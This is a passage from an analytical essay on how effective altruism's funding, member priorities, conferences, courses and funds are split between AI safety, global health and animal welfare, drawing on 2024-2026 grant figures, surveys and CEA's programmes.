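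Reardon thought that AI safety would suffer from this too. He urged people working on AI to look at the horrors of factory farming from time to time and explain why their own project matters more. Factory farming is certain and happening now, so they would have to say how their work reduces the risk of catastrophe and how likely it is to succeed. One reader agreed with much of his post but objected to his treating veganism as a sign of moral seriousness, arguing that going vegan is among the least cost-effective ways of doing good.

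## How much of effective altruism's money, people and attention goes to AI

Robinson told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). This contrasts with critics' frequent claim that EA is now mostly about AI. In the same interview, he said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause. Both of his statements could be true, because a movement can spend most of its money on one problem while talking mostly about another.

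### Donations and grants in 2025

The broadest recent count is *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo by Moore (2026) for Giving What We Can. It measures "money moved", meaning donations that end up with projects an impact-focused evaluator has recommended or funded. EA-related organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, compared with about $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly half went to global health and about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks (worldwide disasters, chiefly from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war). These shares are approximate because Moore sorted the money by cause with help from the AI model Claude, and because several funders supplied no figures, including an AI safety fund that probably still gives more than $10 million a year.

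Two organisations moved most of the money. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion, and GiveWell moved about $490 million from donors other than Coefficient. Each cause's share therefore depends a lot on whether GiveWell's donors count as part of EA. Moore gives the shares without Coefficient and without both organisations, but not without GiveWell alone. Based on the rounded figures, excluding GiveWell leaves about $1.49 billion. Global health received about $546 million of that (37%), with $350 million from Coefficient and $196 million from the smaller organisations. Catastrophic risks received about $598 million (40%).

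| Whose money counts | Total, 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about $2bn | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Everyone except GiveWell's other donors | about $1.5bn | 37% | 40% | 10% |
| Everyone except Coefficient | about $1bn | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Neither GiveWell nor Coefficient | about $490m | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Coefficient only | about $1bn | 35% | 50% | 10% |

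Without GiveWell's donors, catastrophic risks come out slightly ahead, but the three-point gap is too small to trust given such rough inputs. It makes sense to include these donors when estimating how EA's ideas influence giving, because they act on the kind of reasoning EA promotes, even though many may never have been to an EA event. Coefficient's figures are a better guide to what the movement's largest institution chooses to fund.

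Catastrophic risk is also a wider category than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports 2025 commitments of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, and $65 million for biosecurity. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety alone. A critic could therefore correctly say that half of Coefficient's money went to catastrophic risks, and a defender that about 15% went to technical AI safety.

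Even a high estimate of AI funding supports Robinson's claim about 2025. If all the catastrophic-risk money in Moore's count except Coefficient's $65 million for biosecurity went to AI, then AI received about $533 million, or 27% of the total, and global health received nearly twice as much. If AI received only the $351 million that Coefficient reports, global health received about three times as much.

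Moore's figure of $490 million is close to what GiveWell raised from individual donors, but GiveWell spent less than that. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) puts the money it directed to programmes in the year to January 2026 at $427 million. Coefficient funded $128 million of GiveWell's grantmaking that year, which leaves about $299 million from everyone else. Using this smaller sum lowers global health's share of the total to about 47% and raises that of catastrophic risks to 33%, but the order stays the same.

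#### Smaller funders and individual donors

EA Funds is too small to affect these totals. Moore puts it among the organisations that moved more than $10 million in 2025, well below GiveWell. Its *Animal Welfare Fund* approved about $2.5 million in the second half of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) leans much more towards AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations SFF recommended for funding to sort them by cause, and found that 86% of about $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

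Global health has an even bigger lead in donors than in dollars. GiveWell had more than 35,000 donors in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to its fund for catastrophic risks from emerging technology. This comparison is incomplete because other funds also accept small donations for AI safety. Still, Coefficient's large grants can make it easy to overlook how many ordinary donors still give to malaria nets and vaccines.

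#### Who counts as an EA funder

These counts start with a list of organisations someone considers part of EA. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Rubens, 2025) objected that all sorts of funders support charities EA would recommend, and that most "EA funding" might come from funders not on any such list. Counting every funder of cost-effective health programmes would make AI's share much smaller, though AI companies' spending on safety work could be counted too. The commenter suggested starting from the charities and tracing where their money comes from, but Rubens had found the data much harder to get than expected.

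In the first version of the analysis, Rubens suggested that AI and other longtermist priorities were reducing funding for global health in 2025. After readers supplied missing data, Rubens withdrew some of the conclusions and wrote that the new figures contradicted the idea of an overall decline in EA funding. A separate analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants found that funding for AI had increased, while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. This evidence doesn't show what donors would have done if EA had never taken up AI, but it gives little support to the idea that the growth in AI funding came at the expense of global health.

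### The gap narrowed in 2026

Robinson's claim is harder to assess for 2026, because Coefficient greatly increased its spending on both causes.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $100m | $100m | $1bn |

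In March, the chief executive warned in a letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. But in August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI, more than it did in all of 2025.

The increase for global health came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving added $825 million to the $175 million it had set aside for GiveWell's recommendations that year, bringing the total to $1 billion. Coefficient had expected the original $175 million to be a little over 10% of its 2026 giving (Coefficient Giving, *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge".

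Adding this $1 billion to GiveWell's own total would count some money twice. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, and much of that will be Coefficient's money. A commenter on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* thought Coefficient's grant would cover most or all of what GiveWell planned to spend, which would free other donors to give elsewhere. Another replied that GiveWell's plans could grow if it received more.

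By a rough projection, that July decision probably moved global health ahead of AI in 2026 funding. The projection assumes that GiveWell's other donors give about $500 million, as they did in 2025, and that Coefficient's other global health funding stays at about $250 million. With the $1 billion for GiveWell, donors would commit about $1.75 billion to global health, against a little over $1 billion from Coefficient for AI. If GiveWell makes only $1 billion of grants in 2026 and saves the rest, about $1.25 billion would reach global health programmes. If Coefficient had kept to its original $175 million for GiveWell, donors would have committed only about $925 million to global health, probably less than for AI.

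So global health probably stayed ahead of AI in 2026, but "much more" describes the gap less well than it did in 2025. One foundation's decision may have kept AI from overtaking global health. Good Ventures still supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, although Coefficient raised over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount.

Coefficient Giving is surging its global health spending mainly because it expects much more money for the cause in the coming years and wants charities to be ready for it. It also thinks that if the world handles advanced AI safely, the world could become so much richer that poor countries need less aid, which is another reason to spend sooner. In the process, it halved the amount of good it requires from each extra dollar of its health and wellbeing grants. So AI did not leave global health short of money in 2026, at least at Coefficient,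 though the surge may not last.

### What members think should come first

The newest survey evidence comes from *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), which analysed about 1,850 responses. On average, respondents rated AI risks and global health about equally, just below "near-top priority". They could rate several causes as a top priority, and 35% did so for AI, 30% for global health, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity. Global health was clearly ahead in the first EA Survey, in 2015, and since 2022 only AI and animal welfare have risen.

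The survey also asked people to divide EA's resources between broad groups of causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the averages for all respondents and for those who described their engagement as considerable or high. Pedersen and Moss give two figures for less engaged respondents.

| Preferred share of resources | Everyone | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
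|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including catastrophic risks | 35.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Present-day causes focused on people | 36.6% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Present-day causes focused on animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | not given |

(The published averages for everyone add up to slightly more than 100%, because another 10% went to other causes.)

Highly engaged members wanted to give longtermist causes the largest share, but still less than 40%, and AI is only one of those causes. People invited to the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum wanted about 65% to go to existential risk. The questions differed, so the gap isn't exact, but it is large enough to suggest that the leaders CEA consults lean further towards existential risk than highly engaged members in general.

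Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or any other factor in the survey. Perhaps people learn the case for prioritizing AI as they become more involved, or perhaps those who reject it leave. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. The results are from 2024, so they also don't show how members reacted to the AI progress of the following two years. One reader of Ballan's summary asked why there was no survey in 2025.

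Responses to the previous *EA Survey* look much more lopsided, with 47% of highly engaged respondents giving their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a present-day one. This difference doesn't show that members have since become much more balanced, because the earlier question was about which cause came first and the 2024 question was about how to divide resources. Someone who puts AI first may still want to spend most of the money on other causes.

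The clearest mismatch between members' preferences and actual spending is in animal welfare. Members would give it about a quarter of EA's resources, but it received only about a tenth of the money in 2025. Catastrophic risks received about 30%, fairly close to the 35% that members wanted for longtermist causes.

#### Where members work

Nobody appears to have published a recent count of EA members by employer. The 2018 tally of newsletter organisations is too old to be much use. Staff numbers at individual organisations show only that several causes are growing. GiveWell's research team, for instance, grew from 38 people to 79 in two years.

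Anyone counting would also have to decide which AI safety workers belong to EA. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, observes that AI safety now has its own ways of bringing people in, and that many people join because they care about AI, not because of EA. Olvera thinks AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement. If so, a critic who counts everyone in AI safety as an effective altruist will overstate how much of EA works on AI. But a defender who excludes organisations because they have dropped the EA name will understate it.

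### Attention

Robinson's remark that AI safety gets the most emphasis is credible partly because it doesn't help his case. It also fits CEA's own programmes. Robinson reported in 2024 that 64% of the cause-specific sessions on EA Global's main stages in 2023 covered existential risk. But the sessions CEA put on may not reflect what members choose to read and discuss.

There doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of recent EA Forum posts by cause, though one would help show where attention goes. A useful breakdown would weight posts by the time people spend reading them, so that a widely read essay counts for more than a short announcement. It would also need a rule for posts that involve more than one cause, such as an argument about whether AI will end factory farming. Weighting by votes would be less useful, since votes measure approval as well as interest.

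A high share of AI jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board would partly reflect its 2025 change of strategy, and wouldn't show that EA organisations had stopped hiring for other causes. The best evidence on jobs and Forum votes is an impression from a member called Denkenberger, and it concerns only one AI company, Anthropic.

### Who pays to build the community

Recruiting and supporting members is a small part of EA's spending, but it affects the other measures. CEA's 2025 costs equaled about 1% of the money in Moore's count. A conference or course can influence where someone works or donates for decades.

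Robinson described CEA's main funder in 2024, Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team, as focused primarily on risks from emerging technologies. According to Open Philanthropy, that team's budget also covered $602,000 of EA Funds' operating costs for 2025, even though EA Funds also gives to animal welfare and global health. Classifying all this money by the funder's label would count it as spending on catastrophic risks, although it also supports people who care about other causes.

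Both descriptions are fair, but the label matters when grants come up for renewal. If CEA became much better at producing animal advocates and worse at producing people to work on AI, the team funding it would have less reason to keep doing so. Robinson said in 2024 that it was uncertain whether future money would come from one part of Open Philanthropy or several, so the arrangement may have changed since.

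Coefficient also has a fund for effective giving and careers, which is more closely connected to global health. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports more than 60 grants since 2022, totalling over $30 million. The grants pay for work such as raising money for health programmes, helping people into impactful careers and starting new charities. Moore says the fund's budget rose from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026.

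AI safety has a large recruitment budget of its own. Kairos, which develops talent for AI safety, announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. That is more than the reported total for the first four years of the effective giving and careers fund. Even if CEA treated every cause equally, far more programmes would still be trying to recruit people interested in AI than people interested in other causes.

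### The money expected from Anthropic

A much larger change could come from people who own shares in Anthropic, several of whom were involved in EA before they became rich. Moore notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge as a student, but eNCA reports he now distances himself from the movement. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of EA who also works at Anthropic.

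On 23 November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* reported that Anthropic had just opened its initial public offering at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. A listing makes shares easier to sell but doesn't by itself produce donations. Employees often have to wait some months before selling, and the price can fall in the meantime.

Estimates of the eventual sum are speculative. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* mentions pledges by Anthropic's founders to donate 80% of their wealth. It also cites a model's estimate that $27–76 billion would be available for EA-aligned giving, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. The wiki's text is machine-written and should carry little weight. Still, all of EA moved about $2 billion in 2025, so even a tenth of the low estimate, spent over a few years, could greatly change the movement's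 finances.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains why such forecasts are so uncertain. It doesn't name Anthropic, but it says that future money for global health depends on three things, which multiply together:

money for a cause = value of the assets × share donated soon × share of donations going to that cause

As a made-up example, if donors hold $100 billion, give away 10% soon and send 30% of that to global health, that cause receives $3 billion. If each number is half as large, it receives $375 million, an eighth as much. Coefficient thinks future funding is as likely to far exceed its expectations as to be low or zero.

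These donors won't necessarily favour AI. Moore says some of the newly wealthy have given to GiveWell for years, and others are working with organisations such as Coefficient on donations to animal welfare, biosecurity or AI safety. *We're building grantmaking.ai* expects billions of dollars for AI safety, including from staff at AI companies, and raises the concern that the field won't be able to distribute it well. Anthropic's wealth could increase spending on AI and malaria at the same time, but it would also make both more dependent on the price of AI shares.

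#### Whether Anthropic is becoming EA's centre

Richard Ngo argued in the comments on Besceli's post about CEA that Anthropic was already, implicitly, EA's cultural, financial and leadership centre. Ngo cited a claim that most EA talent worked there, then clarified that the original claim was about EA's AI safety talent.

Denkenberger thought the correction mattered because EA as a whole has far more talented people than its AI safety wing. Denkenberger wrote that Anthropic might become the financial centre, but so far only in expectation. On culture and leadership, Denkenberger wrote that Anthropic jobs were a tiny percentage of those 80,000 Hours recommended, and that Anthropic staff did not seem to receive a large share of the votes on the EA Forum. Denkenberger was unsure about the votes and asked Ngo to explain further.

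Michael Dickens agreed that Anthropic was not yet the cultural centre, but thought it could become so if it supplied most of EA's money. He thought that would plausibly be quite bad, because he finds typical views about AI at Anthropic far too reckless. Another commenter hoped that some of the new donations would support criticism and a wider range of ideas within EA.

Denkenberger has the better evidence about May 2026, though job listings and votes would miss much of the influence Ngo had in mind, because senior people can shape a movement through private advice and friendships without posting on its forum. Dickens's point is about the future, and CEA's history supports it, since Robinson said that funders' priorities constrain what CEA can do. Hundreds of donors with different interests would have less control than one foundation. But if most of them worked at the same company, charities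 might hesitate to criticise it, even if nobody asked them to keep quiet.

### Whether EA mostly funds itself

Jacobin takes a more hostile view of the same funding, arguing that EA has become a way to support a self-selecting community around the technology industry and that helping poor people now comes third or fourth. Its main evidence is that in 2025 Coefficient gave nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and only about $150 million to global health and development.

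The figures come from the EA Grants Database, a website that compiles major funders' published grant data and updates it with a script (Foerster, 2026). Published grants are an incomplete record. A commenter on Rubens's analysis warned that Open Philanthropy's public database might then have been missing up to half of its catastrophic-risk spending for 2025. That gap seems to have largely closed by the time Jacobin wrote, because Jacobin's figure for catastrophic risk is close to Moore's. But Jacobin's figure for global health is about $200 million lower than Moore's, and its total is at least $160 million below what Coefficient says it directed. Some of the difference may come from how each source classifies grants. Jacobin is right that catastrophic risks received the most from Coefficient in 2025, but it probably exaggerates how far behind global health was.

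Even a perfect breakdown of spending by cause couldn't establish Jacobin's suspicion that EA funds itself. That would require knowing how much money goes to people who were already part of the community. Some evidence supports the suspicion. Coefficient's recent AI grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory with a long record in the field, and it encourages grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent. Its chief executive disclosed in a footnote to his 2025 letter that his wife works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient has funded since 2019. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions by requiring active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the main investigator. In a small field, quick decisions can easily favour people the funder already knows.

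Other grants went further afield, including $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is also reasonable for a funder to support experienced researchers in a field it helped create, if their work is good. Evidence that Coefficient was turning away outsiders with equally strong proposals would count against it, but Jacobin's totals can't show that.

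Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails EA's own tests because it is neither neglected nor tractable. It cites Anthropic's enormous valuation as evidence that the problem is well funded. But investors value Anthropic mainly for the AI it can sell, and spending on more capable AI may increase the need for safety work. The argument about tractability is stronger. Jacobin says that nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and that several lines of safety research have also made AI more capable. If more research can't reduce the danger, it isn't worth funding, however large the danger is. Coefficient believes that better models have made practical safety research easier. That would justify some of its spending, but it doesn't show whether another billion dollars would achieve much.

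The broad version of Jacobin's criticism fails because EA also funds global health, which helps people outside any insular subculture in California, such as children who sleep under malaria nets. Malaria programmes alone received 39% of the money that GiveWell directed in its 2025 year, and GiveWell expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives. The criticism fits parts of AI safety and community building much better than it fits EA's money as a whole.

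| Measure | Latest figure | Year | Leading cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved across EA | Global health about 50%, catastrophic risks about 30% | 2025 | Global health |
| The same, without GiveWell's other donors | Global health about 37%, catastrophic risks about 40% | 2025 | Too close to call |
| Coefficient Giving's grants | Catastrophic risks about 50%, global health about 35% | 2025 | Catastrophic risks |
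| Coefficient Giving's largest commitments | AI over $1bn expected, GiveWell $1bn | 2026 | Roughly level |
| Donors | GiveWell over 35,000, Longview's risk fund 2,171 | 2025 | Global health |
| Members calling a cause a top priority | AI 35%, global health 30% | 2024 | AI, narrowly |
| Resources, as all members would divide them | Present-day human causes 36.6%, longtermist causes 35.0% | 2024 | Roughly level |
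| Resources, as highly engaged members would divide them | Longtermist causes 38.9%, present-day human causes 29.6% | 2024 | Longtermist causes |
| Where members work | No recent count | – | Unknown |
| Attention | No full count; Robinson says AI safety gets the most emphasis | 2026 | Probably AI |
| CEA's funding | Mostly from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team | 2024 | Catastrophic risks |

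## What CEA's conferences, courses, Forum and funds do in practice

Robinson wrote in 2024 that CEA's main programmes promote EA's principles more than any particular cause. Readers can check part of this claim against the admission rules, syllabuses and event plans that CEA publishes. The admission rules are nearly neutral between causes, and beginners read about poverty and factory farming before they read about AI. But CEA's events for committed members and professionals focus much more on existential risk.

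### Who gets into EA Global

CEA ran 24 EA Global conferences between 2015 and August 2025, according to its *10 years of EA Global* (2025). Attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, and CEA chooses who comes so that those meetings are useful.

CEA's events team explained how it chooses attendees in a post for applicants to its 2025 conferences. One person reads each application, and one or two others look at borderline cases. They mainly want to know whether the applicant understands EA's core ideas and is well placed to act on them in a career, or to help others do so. They may also consider whether the applicant seems willing to change their mind. In 2024 the team accepted 84% of 3,460 applications, up from 76% of 4,036 in 2023. It had started asking for less knowledge of EA from people with long careers, which may explain some of the rise. Students found it harder to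 get in, and about half of first-time undergraduate applicants were accepted to the 2025 Bay Area conference, according to the CEA Groups Team in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*.

The events team says it does not favour any EA cause over another and has no target for the number of attendees from each. An applicant who works on a problem that EA usually ignores can be admitted by explaining why EA is wrong to ignore it, but one who writes only that they plan to improve the world by volunteering at an animal shelter may not be admitted.

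This is the clearest example of a principles-first rule in CEA's programmes, because the principles affect who is admitted. But an applicant with an unusual cause has to argue for it, whereas someone working on malaria or AI safety can rely on the reviewer already knowing the argument. The team can also choose only among people who apply. If animal advocates expect to meet few other animal advocates, many won't apply, however fair the admissions process is.

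One commenter suggested admitting nearly everyone, since the team rejected so few people and feared its reputation for selectivity was discouraging good candidates. The team replied that many more unsuitable people would then apply, and that senior professionals might stop coming if their conversations became less useful.

### What the speakers talk about

The best figures on content are for the three EA Globals of 2023. A third of the main-stage material dealt with questions that cut across causes, such as how to compare them or how to build skills. Robinson broke down the other two-thirds, and multiplying those figures by 67% gives shares of all main-stage material.

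| Main-stage content, 2023 | Share of cause-specific content | Share of all content |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause | – | 33% |
| Existential risk | 64% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% |

Existential risk took up 43% of the programme, three times as much as global health and more than four times as much as animal welfare. Robinson did not give AI's share separately, but it was below 43% if any of those sessions were about pandemics or nuclear war.

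The third of talks that were cross-cause is good evidence that CEA does more than advertise causes. The full share was higher, because workshops and meetups away from the main stages had more of this content. But the talks about particular causes were more lopsided than CEA's rule of thumb, which gives existential risk about half of cause-specific material. They were also more lopsided than the preferences of highly engaged members, who in 2024 wanted 39% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes. Neither comparison is exact, because CEA uses the rule for things like introductory readings, and someone who would spend a quarter of EA's money on animals may not want a quarter of the talks to be about them.

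Before the 2024 London conference, CEA's events team expected about half of the content to cover AI and other catastrophic risks. That was slightly more than in 2023 if the team meant half of all content, but much less if it meant half of the cause-specific talks. CEA does not appear to have published a breakdown for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the balance has changed since Robinson said that CEA would experiment with it.

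CEA's publications about recent conferences suggest a variety of topics but don't measure it. *A reflection on EA Global London: 2025*, by the conference's programme lead, highlights a panel on insect farming and a talk on whether digital systems might be conscious. More than 400 of the 1,596 attendees came to the closing session, where MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed how EA relates to AI safety. CEA promised "the full range of causes" at EA Global in New York that October, including farmed animals, global health, biosecurity and AI safety.

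Even a small share of the programme can matter. In 2022 Angelina Li, who then chose content for EA Global, wanted more on animals and organised a panel on fish and shrimp. One speaker came from the Shrimp Welfare Project, then a little-known charity working on a cause that many people found odd. According to Li's account in the Centre for Effective Altruism's anniversary post, the panel led to an interview with the host of 80,000 Hours' podcast, after which the charity began to get much more attention. It might have found an audience anyway, but the story shows how much depends on the judgement of one or two staff members.

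### The 2024 conference on catastrophic risks

In February 2024 CEA devoted an EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area to global catastrophic risks. It expected the main subjects to be AI safety, biological risk and nuclear security. People from other fields had the same chance of admission as before, but CEA warned them they would probably find the event less useful.

The events team said that its main funders put these risks first and were keen to try conferences on a single theme. Most of the team also leaned towards prioritising these risks, and some wanted to put extra effort into events on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Another reason was that earlier Bay Area conferences had attracted so many people working on AI safety that others had found few colleagues there. With the new label, people from other fields would at least know what to expect.

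When a commenter asked what the team would do with two or three times the budget, an organiser answered that travel grants would probably come first, and that more money might not change the balance between general and specialised events much. So the conference seems to have reflected what staff wanted as well as what funders would pay for.

Several people objected in the comments. One supported recruiting for particular fields but thought other organisations should do it, and called the plan corrosive to a "big tent" movement. Another mainly objected to CEA using the EA Global name for an event that did not represent all of EA. The team had kept the name because creating a new brand was a lot of work for a trial, and because it doubted that many people outside EA thought of catastrophic risks as a single field. Those are sensible reasons for an events team, but they don't answer the second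 critic. CEA says EA is bigger than any one cause, so what the name of its main conference stands for matters more than the work of creating a new brand.

#### What the attendees thought

About 820 people attended the event, and 184 answered the survey reported in the CEA events team's review. A fifth of respondents had never been to an EA Global before. Among the rest, about 46% found the event more valuable than a standard one, 43% about as valuable and 11% less valuable.

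| Average survey answer | Bay Area 2024 (catastrophic risks) | Bay Area 2023 (general) | All three EA Globals of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it (out of 10) | 8.78 | 8.54 | 8.70 |
| New connections | 9.05 | 11.5 | 9.72 |
| Connections that might help their work | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.09 |

The theme made little difference on these measures. Some attendees liked meeting more people in their own field, while others missed the chance to learn from people in different causes or complained that AI had crowded out the other catastrophic risks. About 90% said they would probably have come to a general conference too, so the theme seems to have attracted few new people. The survey could not include anyone who stayed away because of the theme.

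CEA returned to a general theme for its Bay Area conference in 2025 and announced no special theme when it opened applications for its three EA Global conferences in 2026.

#### Do people from different causes talk to each other?

An animal advocate who welcomed the 2024 experiment wanted CEA to go further and mostly replace EA Global with smaller, specialised events. The advocate saw the general conferences as three or four barely related ones in the same building, where animal advocates looked for each other and, if they happened to meet someone in AI safety, often stopped talking soon after each had said what they worked on. The advocate also thought most long-standing members had already argued about causes many times and had little reason to do it again.

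If that experience is typical, it weakens Robinson's argument that a shared community helps people change their minds. His evidence was a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining EA. The survey shows that people in EA change causes, but not that conferences persuade them to. The commenter thought a local group was a cheaper place to ask a beginner's questions about AI than an event costing $1,500 to $2,500 per person. That objection is somewhat weaker now, since the 2025 London conference had a net cost of about $850 per person. CEA could test the rest of the objection, as the commenter proposed, by asking attendees how much they gained from people outside their own cause.

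### Events by invitation

CEA also helps specialists run smaller events. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes a residential meeting for about 160 professionals who worked on existential risk or funded such work. Eight advisers chose some of the guests, and CEA asked about 25 other people to recommend guests the community might not know. CEA wanted guests to discuss important questions that no research group had fully taken on, and to leave with better plans.

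In early 2024 Benjamin Todd attended the Bay Area conference and what appears to have been the second of these summits. Todd (2024) reports in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that he had more than 25 one-to-one conversations at the two events about what the field needed. Someone working on existential risk could therefore attend two CEA-supported events on the subject within about a month.

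By August 2024, the same CEA team had also supported one summit on effective giving. CEA had explored holding a conference on global health and, less thoroughly, one on farmed animals. The events team had preferred the idea of an AI safety conference to another conference on catastrophic risks in general, because it was more likely to reach people outside EA, but the team felt it lacked the expertise and authority to run one alone. By August 2025, one of the team's members had the title "AI Events Program Lead", so AI events had apparently become a separate job.

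None of this breaks CEA's promise, because Robinson said from the start that its work would not be "principles only". But CEA's staff have spent more of their limited time on specialised events about existential risk than on similar events for other causes.

### The introductory course

Beginners encounter a different mix of topics. In *Getting Good*, an essay about attending EA Global in New York, Levov (2026) recalls a college talk in which Robinson told the story of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Peter Singer used the story to argue that people should help distant strangers. CEA's introductory course begins with similar material.

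The course is free and lasts eight weeks. Participants spend about two hours a week on readings, podcasts or videos, then discuss them online for an hour and a half in groups of four to eight. In 2024, the first three weeks used global health to show how much charities differ in impact, and animal welfare to introduce "radical empathy". The next three covered longtermism, risks from AI and the "most important century" thesis, which holds that advanced AI could make this century the most consequential in history. The last two covered thinking for oneself, less common causes and putting the ideas into practice.

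CEA has kept at least the opening weeks of the course. Its *Intro to effective altruism*, which advertises a course starting in November 2026, covers careful thinking in the first week, global poverty in the second and whether animal suffering matters in the third. Poverty and animals therefore get only about a week each, so the split between three weeks on global health and animals and three on the long-term future is less even than it sounds.

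Putting AI later makes sense because people who have seen how much charities differ, and have thought about whether distance or species should matter, are better prepared to judge an argument about future people. It also means that anyone who drops out after three weeks has read about poverty and animals but perhaps not about AI.

It could also make the course look broader to outsiders than it is. The same page lists five questions that participants will explore: whom to help, how much better the best options are, how to prevent the next pandemic, how climate change compares with other risks, and how to have an impact with a career. None mentions AI. Adding a question about AI would be an easy way to answer critics who think CEA hides its preference from newcomers.

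AI probably had its place in the course before the boom that followed ChatGPT. *We're revamping the intro fellowship* (2025) is an April Fools' post, but its jokes depend on a real complaint from group organisers that the syllabus was by then about three years old, which would date it to the first half of 2022. The readings also form the fourth edition of the EA Handbook, whose second edition caused the 2018 quarrel. CEA consulted community members and subject experts this time, and it tells readers that other people would have chosen different readings.

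#### What comes after the introduction

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Courses on effective altruism* lists four courses that CEA ran in 2026: an introduction, an In-Depth Program, a bootcamp for people who want to change careers, and a reading group on Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. The page also links to a course on animal advocacy by another organisation, Animal Advocacy Careers, but it includes no course on global health. Existential risk is the only cause on the list with its own CEA course. That may reflect where good courses already exist, but it is another case of CEA putting its own effort into existential risk.

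The In-Depth Program, which CEA once criticised for giving AI and biological risk too much attention, now lets each discussion group choose its topics for several weeks. Participants' interests, as well as the staff's, therefore affect the balance of topics. The bootcamp began in 2025 as a four-day online course, after CEA considered its usual eight-week format. CEA says the bootcamp helps people find high-impact careers that match their skills, and does not specify a cause.

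CEA's forms also describe causes differently as people get more involved. The examples of causes in the *EA Virtual Program Application* include climate, economic inequality, education and employment, as well as animal welfare and existential risk. The *Funding Approved Organizer* form, which organisers fill in to apply for money, asks about actions they have taken in a "Primary EA Cause Area", such as global health, AI safety and policy, biosecurity, factory farming or information security. CEA says the answers inform its grants.

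The second list still covers all the main causes. But an organiser who has spent years on education or inequality seems to have less to report than one who has worked in AI policy. Besceli regretted a similar incentive in the grants programme he once managed.

### The Forum, local groups and the website

Robinson said that CEA does not approve or reject EA Forum posts based on the cause they support, and that it tries to highlight posts about a variety of causes on the Forum and in its newsletter. CEA also runs themed events whose outcome it doesn't set in advance, such as the Donation Election, in which readers vote on which charities should receive a pot of money. Under this policy, a post about malaria can appear as freely as one about AI, but readers' votes and interests still decide how many people see it.

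Unlike most parts of CEA, the Forum barely grew in 2025. About 11,400 users logged in, 1% more than in 2024. CEA was pleased to have ended two years of decline while cutting the staff time it spent on the site by more than half.

CEA says it supports local groups whose members prioritise different causes. It gives most university groups fairly light support and works more closely with groups at a few pilot universities, including a revived group at Stanford. The pilot groups' introductory events attracted 638 people in 2025, up from 205. Published figures for groups cover attendance and engagement, but not which causes members discuss or choose.

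Many people first read about EA on effectivealtruism.org, which CEA redesigned in 2025 to make the ideas clearer and help readers take a next step. The share of visitors who sign up for the newsletter rose from 0.6% to 2.6%. The people recommending conferences on the site's page *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* include the head of J-PAL, which runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, and the chair of the Animal Welfare Fund. Newcomers to the site are likely to find poverty and animals featured prominently, as they are in the introductory course.

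### EA Funds

When CEA merged with EA Funds in July 2025, it took on a direct role in raising and granting money for particular causes. The four funds cover animal welfare, global health and development, the long-term future, and EA's own infrastructure.

Animal welfare did best in the first year. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to Zach and Oscar. Its full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, published a three-year strategy and started seeking out projects instead of only waiting for applications. Animal welfare had received the smallest share of the main stages at EA Global in 2023, so the prominence CEA gives a cause at its conferences is a poor guide to whether that cause's fund will grow. However, much of the fund's work began before the merger, so the result reflects Sarek's team and its donors more than CEA's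 priorities.

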